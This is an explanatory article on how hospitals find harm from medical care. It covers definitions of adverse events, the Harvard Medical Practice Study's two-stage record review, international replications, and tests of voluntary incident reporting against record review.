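# Record review, trigger tools and voluntary reporting: finding harm in hospitals and in AI-assisted work

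## What counts as harm from care, and why it has to be looked for

Medical care injures some patients. A drug makes a patient bleed, or a curable disease goes untreated because nobody read a test result. Researchers use the term "adverse event" for harm that medical care caused or contributed to, as opposed to harm from the patient's illness. Hospitals learn of adverse events mainly in two ways. In voluntary reporting, staff who notice a problem decide whether to report it. In record review, trained readers look for harm in a sample of patients' records, whether or not anyone reported it. Organisations whose staff make decisions with the help of AI systems now face a similar choice between waiting for people to report the mistakes they notice and checking a sample of past decisions.

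Harm in hospitals is common. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a summary by the inspector general of the US health department, reports that 25% of Medicare patients were harmed during a hospital stay in October 2018. (Medicare is the federal insurance programme, mainly for people over 65.) Better care could have prevented 43% of the events. PSNet's *The safety of inpatient health care*, on the patient safety site of a US government agency, summarises a separate study of more than 2,800 records from 11 American hospitals. Reviewers found at least one adverse event in nearly a quarter of the records, and at least one preventable event in about 7% of admissions. Most such harm passes quickly, but some is lasting or fatal. In a follow-up to its own study, the inspector general's office found that hospitals had captured only half of the harm events.

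Hospitals miss harm partly because their patients are ill to begin with, and staff expect some of them to get worse. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) retells a case from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large American record review. A man had rectal bleeding, a limited examination of his bowel showed nothing, and his doctor reassured him. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The injury was that the cancer had advanced further than it had to, and someone who read only the record of his last admission would not see that.

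Staff regard other injuries as known complications. Another patient in the Harvard study had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The examination probably caused the stroke, but staff could easily have blamed bad luck because the doctors had good reason to do the examination and did it properly.

Many different people also care for each patient. PSNet describes a patient with newly diagnosed heart failure who goes home with a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, but with no early blood test planned. Ten days later the patient arrives in the emergency department with injured kidneys and dangerously low potassium. The doctor who prescribed the diuretic may never learn about the emergency visit.

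### One overdose and the terms for it

In an invented case, a woman of 74 comes into hospital on Monday with a clot in her leg. She needs a blood thinner, and doctors set the dose by body weight. She weighs 60 kilograms, but the doctor who writes the order uses an old entry of 90, so she gets one and a half times the right dose. On Wednesday she vomits blood. A different doctor sees in the notes that she once had a stomach ulcer and treats her for a bleeding ulcer. She needs a transfusion and goes home four days late. The Monday doctor never learns of the bleed, the Wednesday doctor never checks the weight, and the nurse who gave the injections followed the order.

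The error is the Monday order. FSU College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions* gives the definition used by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, under which an error is either a sound plan carried out wrongly or a plan that was wrong from the start. The order would be an error even if the woman had not been harmed.

If a pharmacist had spotted the wrong weight and stopped the order, that would have been a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not. On PSNet's definition, it would also have been a near miss if the patient had received the overdose and by luck not bled. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) uses the term only for events that never reached the patient. Suppose a nurse hands a patient the wrong pills, and the patient recognises the mistake and does not take them. PSNet gives this as an example of a near miss, but IHI classes it as an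 incident because the pills reached the patient. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore count "near misses" on identical wards and get different totals.

Wednesday's bleed is an adverse event, and a preventable one because it followed from an error. If the woman had bled on the right dose, as sometimes happens with blood thinners, the bleed would still be an adverse event, but not a preventable one. PSNet adds a category in between, the ameliorable adverse event, which is an injury that nobody could have prevented but that different care would have made much less severe. The bleed would fit this category if the dose had been correct and the bleed unavoidable, but nobody had taken a blood count on Tuesday.

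Errors and adverse events overlap only partly, because most errors injure no one and many adverse events involve no error. *What is an error?*, a literature review written after the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* made medical error a national issue in the United States, found no study that directly examined how errors and adverse events relate. A hospital therefore can't infer its rate of harm from its rate of errors.

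### Where the definitions move

Whether the woman's bleed enters the statistics depends on who is counting. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 items that such studies should disclose, many of which concern choices that change the count.

Definitions of harm differ in how severe an injury must be. The Harvard reviewers counted an injury only if it prolonged the stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or caused death. The Global Trigger Tool, a later IHI method in which reviewers search records for clues to harm, requires only that the injury called for extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care. The woman's bleed counts under both because it kept her in hospital four extra days. If an antidote had stopped it by evening and she had gone home on time and well, only the Global Trigger Tool would count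 it.

The Harvard method counts more harm from omissions than the Global Trigger Tool does. Suppose a ward forgot to give a preventive blood thinner to a bedridden patient, who then developed a clot. Harvard-style reviewers would probably record an adverse event. Users of the Global Trigger Tool would not, because the tool excludes harm from care that staff failed to give. The tool's defenders argue that the list of things doctors ought to do changes every year, and that hindsight especially distorts judgments about omissions. Researchers who include omissions answer that these cases are an important source of learning. Both arguments seem right, which is presumably why the disagreement has lasted.

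Reviewers also have to decide how sure they must be that care was to blame. "Caused by" is a stricter test than "contributed to", and the difference matters in the woman's case because her old ulcer and the overdose may both have played a part. Studies that follow the Harvard method use a six-point scale, from virtually no evidence that care was the cause to virtual certainty. They typically count cases rated 4 or higher, where care is more likely than not the cause. Cases rated 4 and 6 then count equally in the total. Griffey and colleagues warn against collapsing scales in this way without a stated reason.

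Smaller conventions also affect the count. If the woman had left on Tuesday and bled at home, a review that stopped at discharge would miss the bleed, but some studies include events discovered within 30 days. If the transfusion had then caused a reaction, one team might count two events and another a single cascade.

Whether a harm counts as preventable depends on current medical knowledge. PSNet gives the example of infections from central lines, which are catheters in large veins. After researchers published a set of precautions that prevented many of these infections, reviewers may have begun to judge all of them preventable. The preventable share of harm could then rise even if care stayed the same or improved. IHI leaves preventability out of the Global Trigger Tool because an injury that nobody can prevent today may be preventable after the next innovation. Negligence is a narrower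 idea than preventable harm and means care below the standard that the community expects of its clinicians.

### Four places to look

PSNet's *Measuring errors and adverse events in health care* summarises an article on eight methods, including autopsies and malpractice claims, for finding errors and harm. Four sources are enough to follow most of the argument.

- Voluntary reports contain what staff noticed and chose to write down. PSNet's *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019) notes that nurses submit most of them in hospitals and doctors relatively few.
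- Record review draws on the detail of the clinical record, and researchers commonly treat it as the gold standard, but it takes a lot of labour and depends on what staff documented.
- Discharge codes, which hospitals assign to diagnoses and procedures largely for billing, are cheap and cover every patient, but they carry little clinical detail.
- Direct observation means that someone watches the work as it happens, and so can see errors that leave no trace on paper.

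In the invented case, nobody would have filed a voluntary report, because nobody knew there was anything to report. The discharge codes might show a bleeding ulcer. An observer would have had to be there on Monday to see the error. A reviewer with the whole record could find 60 kilograms on the nursing chart and 90 on the order.

### Reading a count

Researchers need a few measures to compare methods, and one table of invented numbers is enough to define them. Suppose a screening method flags 150 of 1,000 admissions for possible harm, and a panel of experts then reviews all 1,000 and determines which patients had an adverse event.

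| | Adverse event | No adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmed patients that the method flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unharmed patients that it does not flag, here 830 of 900, or about 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who were harmed, here 80 of 150, or about 53%.

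A method can have a high positive predictive value and still miss most harm. If staff had filed reports on 5 of the 100 harmed patients and on nobody else, every report would be correct, so the positive predictive value would be 100%, but the sensitivity would be only 5%. Someone who read only the reports could not tell that 95 other patients had been harmed. Positive predictive value also falls when harm is rare. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had an adverse event, a method with the sensitivity and specificity in the table would flag 8 of them along with about 77 unharmed patients, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

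In practice, the "truth" against which a screening method is tested is itself a judgment that experts make from the record. If the experts overlook an injury that the method also missed, the injury drops out of the calculation and the method's sensitivity looks better than it is. This is why it matters whether reviewers agree with one another.

Raw agreement is a poor guide, since two reviewers who hardly ever find anything will agree on nearly every record. Kappa corrects for this. Let the rows of the table now be one reviewer's verdicts and the columns a second reviewer's. They agree on 910 of 1,000 records, or 0.91. The first reviewer answers yes in 15% of cases and the second in 10%, so if they answered at random at those rates they would still agree 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78 of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

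κ = (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 91% raw agreement can correspond to a much lower kappa. Griffey and colleagues cite a study of children's care that required each reviewer to reach 0.8 before collecting any data. That requirement is demanding, since even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred, according to PSNet.

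The last term is the denominator, the number of patients, days or decisions at risk. In the table it is 1,000 admissions, so 100 harmed patients is a rate of 10%. Without the denominator, a reader can't tell whether 100 harmed patients means a dangerous small hospital or a safe large one. It also matters whether a rate counts injuries or injured patients, because one patient can suffer several injuries. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, cites a study of North Carolina hospitals that found 25 harms per 100 admissions, while 18% of patients had been harmed. Both are reasonable measures of harm, but comparing one hospital's harms per 100 admissions with another's percentage of patients harmed would be misleading.

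### Counting harm and learning from cases

Voluntary reports have no such denominator. Charles Billings ran the best-known reporting system, NASA's for aviation, for some twenty years. Vincent (2007) writes in *Incident reporting and patient safety* that Billings thought counting incidents was largely a waste of time, because reports capture only a fraction of what happens and one seldom knows the population they come from. Billings valued the reports for their narratives, provided that someone who knew the work read them. Vincent thinks a thorough analysis of a few incidents probably teaches more than a quick look at many.

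Vincent suggests that hospitals tried to measure safety by counting reports because they misread aviation. The airline industry already had comprehensive databases of accidents and used reports as an additional source of warnings. To hospitals, it looked as if airlines were using the reports to establish how often serious incidents occurred, and health care adopted the reporting without the databases.

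Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They analysed almost 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals over a decade, 70.3% of which described incidents with no harm to the patient. They found no association between hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates or patients' satisfaction. Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting, though the correlation was weak (0.26). If a hospital's reports double, the hospital may have become more dangerous or its staff may be reporting incidents more openly, and the number alone doesn't show which. The World Health Organization, in the summary of *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020), is a little more hopeful, saying that report data,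 interpreted cautiously, can help people understand the scale of harm as well as its nature.

Record review has the opposite limitation. It can produce a rate, but PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019) repeats IHI's own caution that no trigger tool can identify the cause of harm. A reviewer who finds the woman's bleed can add it to the total and note the wrong weight on the order. The hospital would have to ask the people who were there why the old weight was still in the system and whether the pharmacist had time to check it. If the hospital then changes its ordering screen, it needs the count to tell whether such bleeds have become rarer.

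## The Harvard Medical Practice Study and two-stage record review, 1974 to 1991

Large-scale record review grew out of a dispute about malpractice. In the mid-1970s, and again in the mid-1980s, American patients filed more claims against their doctors, and insurers sharply raised malpractice premiums. According to Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, doctors said they were sued haphazardly, whatever the quality of their care, while lawyers argued that much negligence escaped scrutiny. There was little evidence to settle the matter, because hardly anyone had counted how many patients were injured by medical care, or how many of those injuries came from negligence.

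Insurers' files couldn't supply the numbers because they covered only patients who had made claims. Researchers also had to study patients who hadn't complained, and hospital records were the obvious source.

The California Medical Association tried record review first, in a study of the feasibility of medical insurance published in 1977. Its reviewers searched 20,864 records from 1974 for "potentially compensable events", roughly what later researchers called adverse events. They found these events in 4.6% of hospital stays and negligent injuries in 0.8%. But the association used a convenience sample, made up of records that were easy to get rather than randomly selected, so nobody could say how well these rates described California as a whole.

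The Harvard Medical Practice Study was designed to avoid that weakness. New York's health department helped pay for it, and the researchers wanted a figure that would hold for the entire state.

### From 31,429 records to a rate for the state

Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, sampled from the 2,671,863 patients whom New York's acute-care hospitals discharged in 1984, leaving out psychiatric patients and federal hospitals. They picked 51 hospitals at random, then 31,429 records at random from those hospitals' discharges. They took extra records from small, risky specialties such as neurosurgery because a plain random sample would have contained too few of those patients to analyse.

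Having physicians read every record would have cost too much, so the team split the work into two stages. Trained nurses and medical-records analysts first checked each record against 18 screening criteria. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals*, a later study that followed the same approach, has a similar list. It includes an unplanned return to the operating room, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, an infection acquired in hospital, an unexpected death, correspondence suggesting a possible lawsuit and, as the last item, any other undesirable outcome.

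Most of these criteria describe bad outcomes, so a screener can tick them without deciding whether anyone made a mistake. In the invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner, a screener who overlooked the two different weights would still flag the record because she had a complication in hospital.

Two physicians then read each flagged record independently. Nearly all the physician reviewers were certified specialists in internal medicine or surgery. Each used the six-point scale to rate their confidence that medical care had caused an injury. A physician who gave a rating above 1 also assessed the resulting disability and judged whether there had been negligence. The physicians could consult specialists. When the two reviewers disagreed on whether there had been an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the case independently.

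An injury that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge counted if the average confidence rating reached 4, which matches the standard of proof in a civil lawsuit. If one physician rates the woman's bleed 5 and the other, who gives more weight to her old ulcer, rates it 4, the average is 4.5 and the bleed counts. They then rate their confidence that the Monday order was negligent, again with a cut-off of 4.

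The team also needed a rule for injuries caused during one admission and discovered during another, because these could be counted twice. It counted each injury only for the admission in which staff discovered it. Suppose the woman had gone home on Tuesday, bled there and come back on Wednesday. If the Wednesday admission was in the sample, the team would have counted the bleed. If only the first admission was in the sample, the team would have left the bleed out of the rate, even if reviewers found it further on in her file.

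Under this rule, the Harvard rate measures how often injuries came to light during a hospital stay, which is not quite the same as the risk of being injured during one. Of the 1,133 adverse events the team counted, 486 had happened before the sampled admission, either in an earlier hospital stay or in outpatient care. The team reasoned that these earlier injuries would make up for those that came to light only after patients left.

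The last step was to weight the results. If a team reads one in ten neurosurgery records and one in a hundred general medical records, each injury it finds in neurosurgery represents ten in the state, and each injury in general medicine represents a hundred. The Harvard team weighted its count this way and also adjusted for missing records. On average, each of the 1,133 events represented 87 in the state.

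### How much the screening could miss

Hospitals located 30,195 of the sampled records, about 96%. The screeners flagged 7,817 of them, roughly a quarter, and physicians reviewed all but 74 of those, so the published rates are based on 30,121 records. The physicians identified 1,278 adverse events, including those that fell outside the rule on timing, or about one for every six records they read. Screening reduced the physicians' reading by about three-quarters, but most of the records they read contained no adverse event by the study's definition.

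Physicians in the second stage of review see only flagged records, so they cannot catch an injury in a record that the first stage failed to flag. To check for such misses, supervisors screened 1% of the records again with blank forms. If the supervisors' reading is taken as correct, the original screeners had a sensitivity of 89%. This suggests that the screeners worked carefully, but it is weaker evidence that the 18 criteria were adequate, since a supervisor using the same form could also miss an injury that met none of them.

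Missing records could also have concealed some of the worst cases, for example if hospitals had set aside the records of patients who were suing. The team went back to six hospitals and found 154 of 326 missing records. Of these patients, 2.5% had suffered an adverse event, a lower rate than in the main sample, so the missing records probably did not conceal many injuries.

### Injuries, errors and negligence

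Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and that negligence caused 27.6% of these events. Statewide, that came to 98,609 adverse events in 1984, of which 27,179 were caused by negligence. These totals are approximate, since the 95% confidence interval for the adverse event rate runs from 3.2% to 4.2%, or about 85,000 to 112,000 events.

Of the injuries, 56.8% healed within a month, 2.6% left the patient permanently and totally disabled, and 13.6% led to death, or an estimated 13,451 deaths in the state. Brennan and colleagues warn against comparing these deaths with deaths in car accidents. They describe a comatose patient on a ventilator whose lung cancer had spread and whose lung collapsed when a doctor inserted a catheter. The reviewers counted the death as a result of the injury, although the patient might have lived only a few hours or days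 longer without it.

Reviewers blamed negligence for 22% of the injuries that healed within a month and for 51% of those that ended in death. Negligent care may well cause worse injuries, but the reviewers also knew how each case had ended and may have judged decisions more harshly when the patient died. The physicians also agreed much less about negligence than about whether an injury had occurred, so the negligence figures are less reliable than the overall injury rate.

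The risk of injury ranged from 0.6% in the care of newborns to 16.1% in vascular surgery, but the share of injuries due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Insurers charged neurosurgeons and vascular surgeons far more than most other doctors, and these figures suggest that the reason was more dangerous work rather than worse doctors.

A companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), sorted the same 1,133 events by type. Nearly half resulted from operations. The table gives the three most common types and two that stand out for how often they involved negligence. A "therapeutic mishap" is an injury from treatment that involved neither drugs nor an invasive procedure.

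| Type of event | Share of all adverse events | Due to negligence | Disability lasting over six months, or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related | 19.4% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Wound infection after surgery | 13.6% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Technical complication of surgery | 12.9% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| Diagnostic mishap | 8.1% | 75.2% | 47.0% |
| Therapeutic mishap | 7.5% | 76.8% | 35.4% |
| All types | 100% | 27.6% | 24.7% |

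Missed and late diagnoses made up a twelfth of the injuries, but they were among the most harmful, and reviewers usually thought a competent doctor would have avoided them.

The reviewers also noted every reasonably avoidable mistake that might have caused an injury, whether or not it was negligent. They found such errors in 58% of adverse events, about twice the share they attributed to negligence. Leape and colleagues use appendicitis to explain the difference. A surgeon who operates on a patient with convincing signs of appendicitis and finds a healthy appendix has made a diagnostic error but has followed accepted practice. A doctor who misses appendicitis in a patient with the classic history, symptoms and test results has made an error and been negligent.

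The 58% of injuries in which reviewers saw an avoidable mistake mattered more for prevention than the 28% in which they saw negligence. Malpractice law deals only with negligence, so even a perfect system would have ignored about half of the avoidable injuries. Leape and colleagues argued for studying the systemic causes of error, as aviation had done, instead of only looking for doctors to blame.

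In Leape and colleagues' own data, reviewers put only 2.4% of errors in the systems category, which covered problems like broken equipment and thin staffing. One likely reason is that records seldom mention such problems. The researchers give the example of a doctor who fails to diagnose an ectopic pregnancy, one that grows outside the womb. From most records, a reviewer could not tell whether the doctor never thought of it, thought it too unlikely to test for, or ordered a scan on a machine that was broken. The 2.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that systems rarely fail.

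The 58% figure also does not measure how often doctors made errors, because the team looked for errors only where a patient had been injured. Brennan and colleagues considered medical records a poor source of information about negligence that did no harm.

### Few injured patients sued

The Harvard team compared its findings from record review with malpractice claims, not with hospitals' incident reports. Its results therefore can't show how much more harm record review finds than voluntary reporting does, although people sometimes cite the study on that point.

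Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the sampled patients with statewide data on claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim, a weighted rate of 1.53%. Statewide, the team estimated 27,179 negligent injuries against 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was much lower than the one in eight this ratio suggests because, as Localio and colleagues point out, most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not judged to be negligent injuries.

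A claim, like a voluntary report, depends on someone noticing a problem. The patient has to realise that something went wrong, connect it with the care and decide to act. In the invented case, the woman might never learn about the wrong weight, and if she thought her old ulcer had simply bled again, she would have no reason to call a lawyer.

Some of the same researchers repeated the study with 14,700 records from 1992 in Utah and Colorado, two states with much calmer malpractice climates. Studdert and colleagues found that 97% of the negligently injured patients did not sue. In Colorado, negligently injured patients who did not sue were more likely than those who did to be 75 or older, to depend on public insurance and to have only a minor disability. Claims were therefore a small and skewed sample of negligent injuries.

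The finding that many malpractice claims are baseless is more doubtful. Eighteen patients in the Utah and Colorado sample had filed claims. The reviewers judged that 14 of these claims involved no negligence, and that 10 of the 14 involved no adverse event at all. Doctors could cite such figures as proof that most lawsuits are baseless. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, accepts that most people with a valid claim never bring one, which other research confirms. But he argues that the finding about baseless claims rests on limited and insecure evidence, and that the Harvard data could equally support the opposite conclusion.

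The numbers are small, and the nurses' screening may have missed some injuries. In 8 of the 10 claims without an adverse event, the nurse had found none of the 18 criteria, so no physician had looked for an injury in the usual review. Studdert and colleagues (2006) later had physicians review 1,452 closed claims directly and found that only 3% involved no verifiable injury.

Even if the reviewers were right about all 18 claims, patients did not file them at random. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare the mismatch to false positives in screening for a rare disease. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients (2.5%) filed claims, compared with 14 of the other 14,539 (about 0.1%). A negligently injured patient was about 25 times as likely to file a claim as anyone else, but most claims still came from the other patients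 because there were about 90 times as many of them.

### The same method in other countries

Researchers elsewhere adopted the Harvard procedure, and teams in Britain and Canada developed their own versions. *The occurrence, types, consequences and preventability of in-hospital adverse events*, a review of the literature up to 2017, covers 25 two-stage studies from 27 countries.

The teams kept the two stages but changed the details. In the Netherlands, according to *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, nurses read the nursing notes first and opened the medical record only if the notes met none of the criteria. In Lisbon, according to *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals*, researchers chose their sample size by assuming an adverse event rate of 8%, based on the Canadian study.

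Most of these teams found more harm than the Harvard reviewers had. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review of eight studies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives a median adverse event rate of 9.2% of patients. The teams did not all count the same things, so New York's lower figure is not enough to show that its hospitals were unusually safe in 1984. Some teams, like the Harvard reviewers, required a confidence rating of 4 before they attributed an injury to medical care, while others accepted a rating of 2.

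The Australian study shows how much such choices can matter. Wilson, Harrison and colleagues (1995) reviewed 14,179 admissions to 28 hospitals in New South Wales and South Australia and linked 16.6% of them to an adverse event. That was nearly six times the 2.9% rate for Utah and Colorado, although both teams had studied patients from 1992, with samples of similar size and what looked like the same method.

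The American team was still interested in negligence and lawsuits, whereas the Australian team wanted to know how many injuries hospitals could have prevented. The Australians accepted weaker evidence that care had caused an injury. They also counted every adverse event associated with an admission, while the Americans counted only those that belonged in an annual rate of new injuries.

The Harvard estimate depended partly on the rule for which injuries to count. Brennan and colleagues recorded, but left out of their estimate, injuries that staff discovered only after the sampled stay. Including them would have raised the estimate from 3.7% to about 4.2%.

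Investigators from both countries then compared their methods and recounted the Australian data by the American rules. *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events* reports that the Australian rate fell from 16.6% to 10.6%, a drop of more than a third for the same patients and records.

After the recount, a threefold difference remained between the Australian and US rates. In *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II*, Runciman, Webb and colleagues (2000) looked to reviewer behaviour and quality of care for an explanation. Even with shared rules on which injuries to count, a physician still has to decide whether a particular patient's bleed or infection was an injury from care or part of the illness. The overall rates can't show whether Australian hospitals injured more patients or Australian reviewers were more willing to call something an injury.

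## Voluntary reporting and its first tests against the record, 1993 to 2016

Record review supplied the figures that made patient safety a political issue in the United States, but governments responded largely by building systems for staff to report what went wrong. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), the book version of a 1999 Institute of Medicine report, put deaths from medical errors in American hospitals at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of deaths in motor accidents.

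The committee behind the report estimated these deaths by extrapolating from the Harvard study in New York and the later study in Utah and Colorado. For the upper figure, it applied the New York percentages to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. In New York, 3.7% of admissions had an adverse event, 13.6% of those events were fatal, and 58% were due to error.

33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

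The same multiplication with the percentages for Utah and Colorado (2.9%, 6.6% and 53%) gives about 34,000, so the 44,000 must depend on another input, perhaps a higher death rate among preventable injuries than among injuries in general. A weakness of the upper figure is that it assumes error contributed to fatal injuries as often as to all injuries. It also includes patients who were already close to death, as the Harvard team had warned.

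Kohn and colleagues give three reasons why the figures might be too low. The studies ignored minor injuries, two reviewers had to agree before an injury counted as preventable or negligent, and reviewers could see only what staff had written down. Ignoring minor injuries can't have hidden many deaths, but the other two limits could have.

### The aviation model and the laws that followed

The committee looked to aviation for a way to learn from errors. *Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of its report published by National Academies Press, describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who nearly causes an accident can send NASA a confidential report. Staff may contact the pilot for details before storing the report without the pilot's name. The US aviation regulator pays for the system but handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report to an agency that could punish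 them. In the late 1990s the system received over 30,000 reports a year on a budget of about $2 million, or less than $70 a report.

The committee admired this system but did not propose a national version for health care. It feared that hospitals would send too many reports, and that no single group of analysts would understand drug errors, faulty equipment, intensive care and home care equally well. It wanted state governments to require reports of deaths and serious injuries and to publish what they learned, while smaller voluntary systems collected confidential reports of near misses and minor harm.

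The US Congress debated the matter for more than five years (Glendinning, *Patient safety gets boost from law easing fear of reporting*, 2005) before passing a law on voluntary reporting, without the nationwide mandatory system that the committee had wanted. President Bush signed the law on 29 July 2005 (AHRQ PSNet, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*, 2015). Doctors' groups welcomed it because it addressed their fear of lawsuits. The law lets hospitals and doctors send reports to outside experts called patient safety organizations. Federal law makes this material privileged and confidential, and the health department can fine people who breach the confidentiality (HHS, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 Statute and Rule*).

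England and Wales built a national system sooner. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) note in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* that most hospitals there set up local reporting after new risk management standards in 1995. In 2003 the National Patient Safety Agency developed the National Reporting and Learning System to bring the local reports together. The agency hoped to learn from incidents and to identify trends. Identifying trends would require reports that were reasonably representative of what happened in hospitals.

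### How a report gets lost

In the invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner, suppose a nurse weighs her on Thursday, sees that she is 60 kilograms and remembers that the order listed 90. Before she files a report, the nurse has to connect the wrong weight with the bleed and think of the bleed as something to report rather than a known risk of the drug.

She then has to decide whether reporting is worth the trouble. Sari and colleagues list lack of time, lack of feedback and fear of blame or lawsuits among the reasons staff don't report. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found much the same obstacles and named workplaces that punish staff for reporting as a major deterrent. In many hospitals the form also goes to the reporter's manager. If the nurse's manager is responsible for the ward's staffing, the nurse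 may not want to mention that she was looking after twelve patients that day.

If the nurse decides to report, she fills in a form, which Vincent says typically contains a few clinical details and a brief description of the incident. If she writes only that the patient bled while on a blood thinner, the report reaches the hospital's safety staff without the one fact that explains the bleed.

Somebody then triages the incident, grading its severity to decide how much attention it gets. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined 3,142 surgical incidents that staff at Ninewells Hospital in Scotland had reported between 2004 and 2009. Of the 81 graded as most serious, which were the most likely to lead to an investigation, 19 did not meet the hospital's own criteria for that grade, and 31 lacked vital information.

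An investigator would then have to find out why the old weight was still in the system. This takes far more work than collecting the form, and many organisations never do it. Several American states that ran mandatory reporting systems in the 1990s told the Institute of Medicine that they could afford only limited analysis of the reports they received.

Finally, the nurse needs to hear what came of her report, because otherwise she has less reason to file another. Money appears to be a poor substitute for feedback. In one experiment cited in the National Academies Press chapter, people filed more reports of drug reactions while they received a fee for each, but the increase did not last once the payments stopped.

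English family doctors report few incidents, although their regulator advises them to report all of them, including near misses. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* gives a figure of 8,383 reports from general practice to the national system in the year from October 2016, or about one per practice.

### What routine reports missed

Researchers could measure these losses by searching for harm themselves and then checking whether anyone had reported it. *The incident reporting system does not detect adverse drug events* (Cullen, 1995) describes such a test in five units of an American teaching hospital, three of them intensive care. Between February and July 1993, the researchers identified 54 injuries from drugs. Staff had filed an incident report or called the pharmacy hotline about 3 of them. The reports also included one injury that the researchers had missed. Of the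 55 injuries, 26 were serious or life-threatening, and staff had reported only 2 of these.

Cullen's team also asked senior administrators, nursing leaders and staff nurses to vote on each case. All three groups agreed that most of the injuries should have been reported, but that staff would seldom have done so. A clearer rule about what to report would probably not have helped much, because the people who were supposed to follow the existing rule already understood it.

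Sari and colleagues tested reporting more broadly in a large English hospital. They applied a two-stage review like Harvard's to a random sample of 1,006 admissions from early 2004. Nurses flagged 448 records for the doctors, who also read 112 of the others to see what the nurses had missed. The team then looked up the same patients in the hospital's reporting system.

The two methods together found 324 incidents. Record review alone found 270, reports alone found 21, and both found 33. Of the 324 incidents, 136 harmed the patient. Record review found all 136 of these, and the reporting system found 6.

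The overall figure makes reporting look somewhat worse than it was, because the reviewers counted things that staff had no clear duty to report. Sari and colleagues break the incidents down by type:

| Type of incident | Found by either method | Found by review | Found by reports | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 52 | 48 | 29 | 25 |
| Drug problems | 24 | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| Pressure ulcers | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
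| Infections | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Unplanned readmissions | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| All incidents, including other types | 324 | 303 | 54 | 33 |

Some hospitals log infections in a separate system, and not every hospital expects a report when a patient comes back unexpectedly. Among the 139 incidents that staff were always supposed to report, the system captured 54, or 39%, compared with 17% of all incidents. But Sari and colleagues found that leaving out infections hardly changed the result for harm, with reports covering only about 5% of the incidents that hurt someone.

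Staff reported more than half of the falls. A fall happens at a particular moment, a nurse usually finds the patient, and often nobody is obviously to blame, whereas an infection develops over days and no single person sees it happen. Sari and colleagues studied only one hospital, though it sent many reports to the national system. Federal audits later found large gaps in reporting at hospitals across the United States.

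In 1998, Jha and colleagues compared three ways of finding drug injuries on nine units of one hospital over eight months. A computer program searched for signs of a possible injury, such as an order for an antidote, and a reviewer then checked the patient's record. Separate reviewers read charts intensively without knowing what the computer had found. The third method was voluntary reporting, which the researchers encouraged among nurses and pharmacists, so this was a more favourable test of reporting than Cullen's.

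The three methods together found 617 injuries. Chart review found 398 of them, the computer method 275 and voluntary reports 23. Chart review took 55 hours a week, the computer method 11 and reporting 5. Reporting therefore took the least time overall but the most per injury found, about one and a half times as much as chart review and five times as much as the computer method.

Even so, almost every voluntary report concerned an injury that both the computer and the chart reviewers had missed. The computer found 275 injuries and the reviewers found 398, with 76 in common, so together they found 597 of the 617. The other 20 must have come from voluntary reports alone.

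### Asking the doctors

The earliest of these comparisons, O'Neil and colleagues' *Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (1993), had a very different result. It covered all 3,146 admissions to the medical service of an American teaching hospital over four months in 1990 and 1991. The researchers used the hospital's email system to prompt doctors in training to report adverse events. Reviewers later screened the same patients' records, and physicians judged those the screening picked out.

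The doctors reported 89 adverse events and the review found 85. Reporting cost about $15,000, or roughly $170 per event, and review cost about $54,000, or roughly $640 per event. Only 41 patients appeared on both lists. If each patient had one event, the two methods together found 89 + 85 − 41 = 133 events, and fewer than a third of these were on both lists.

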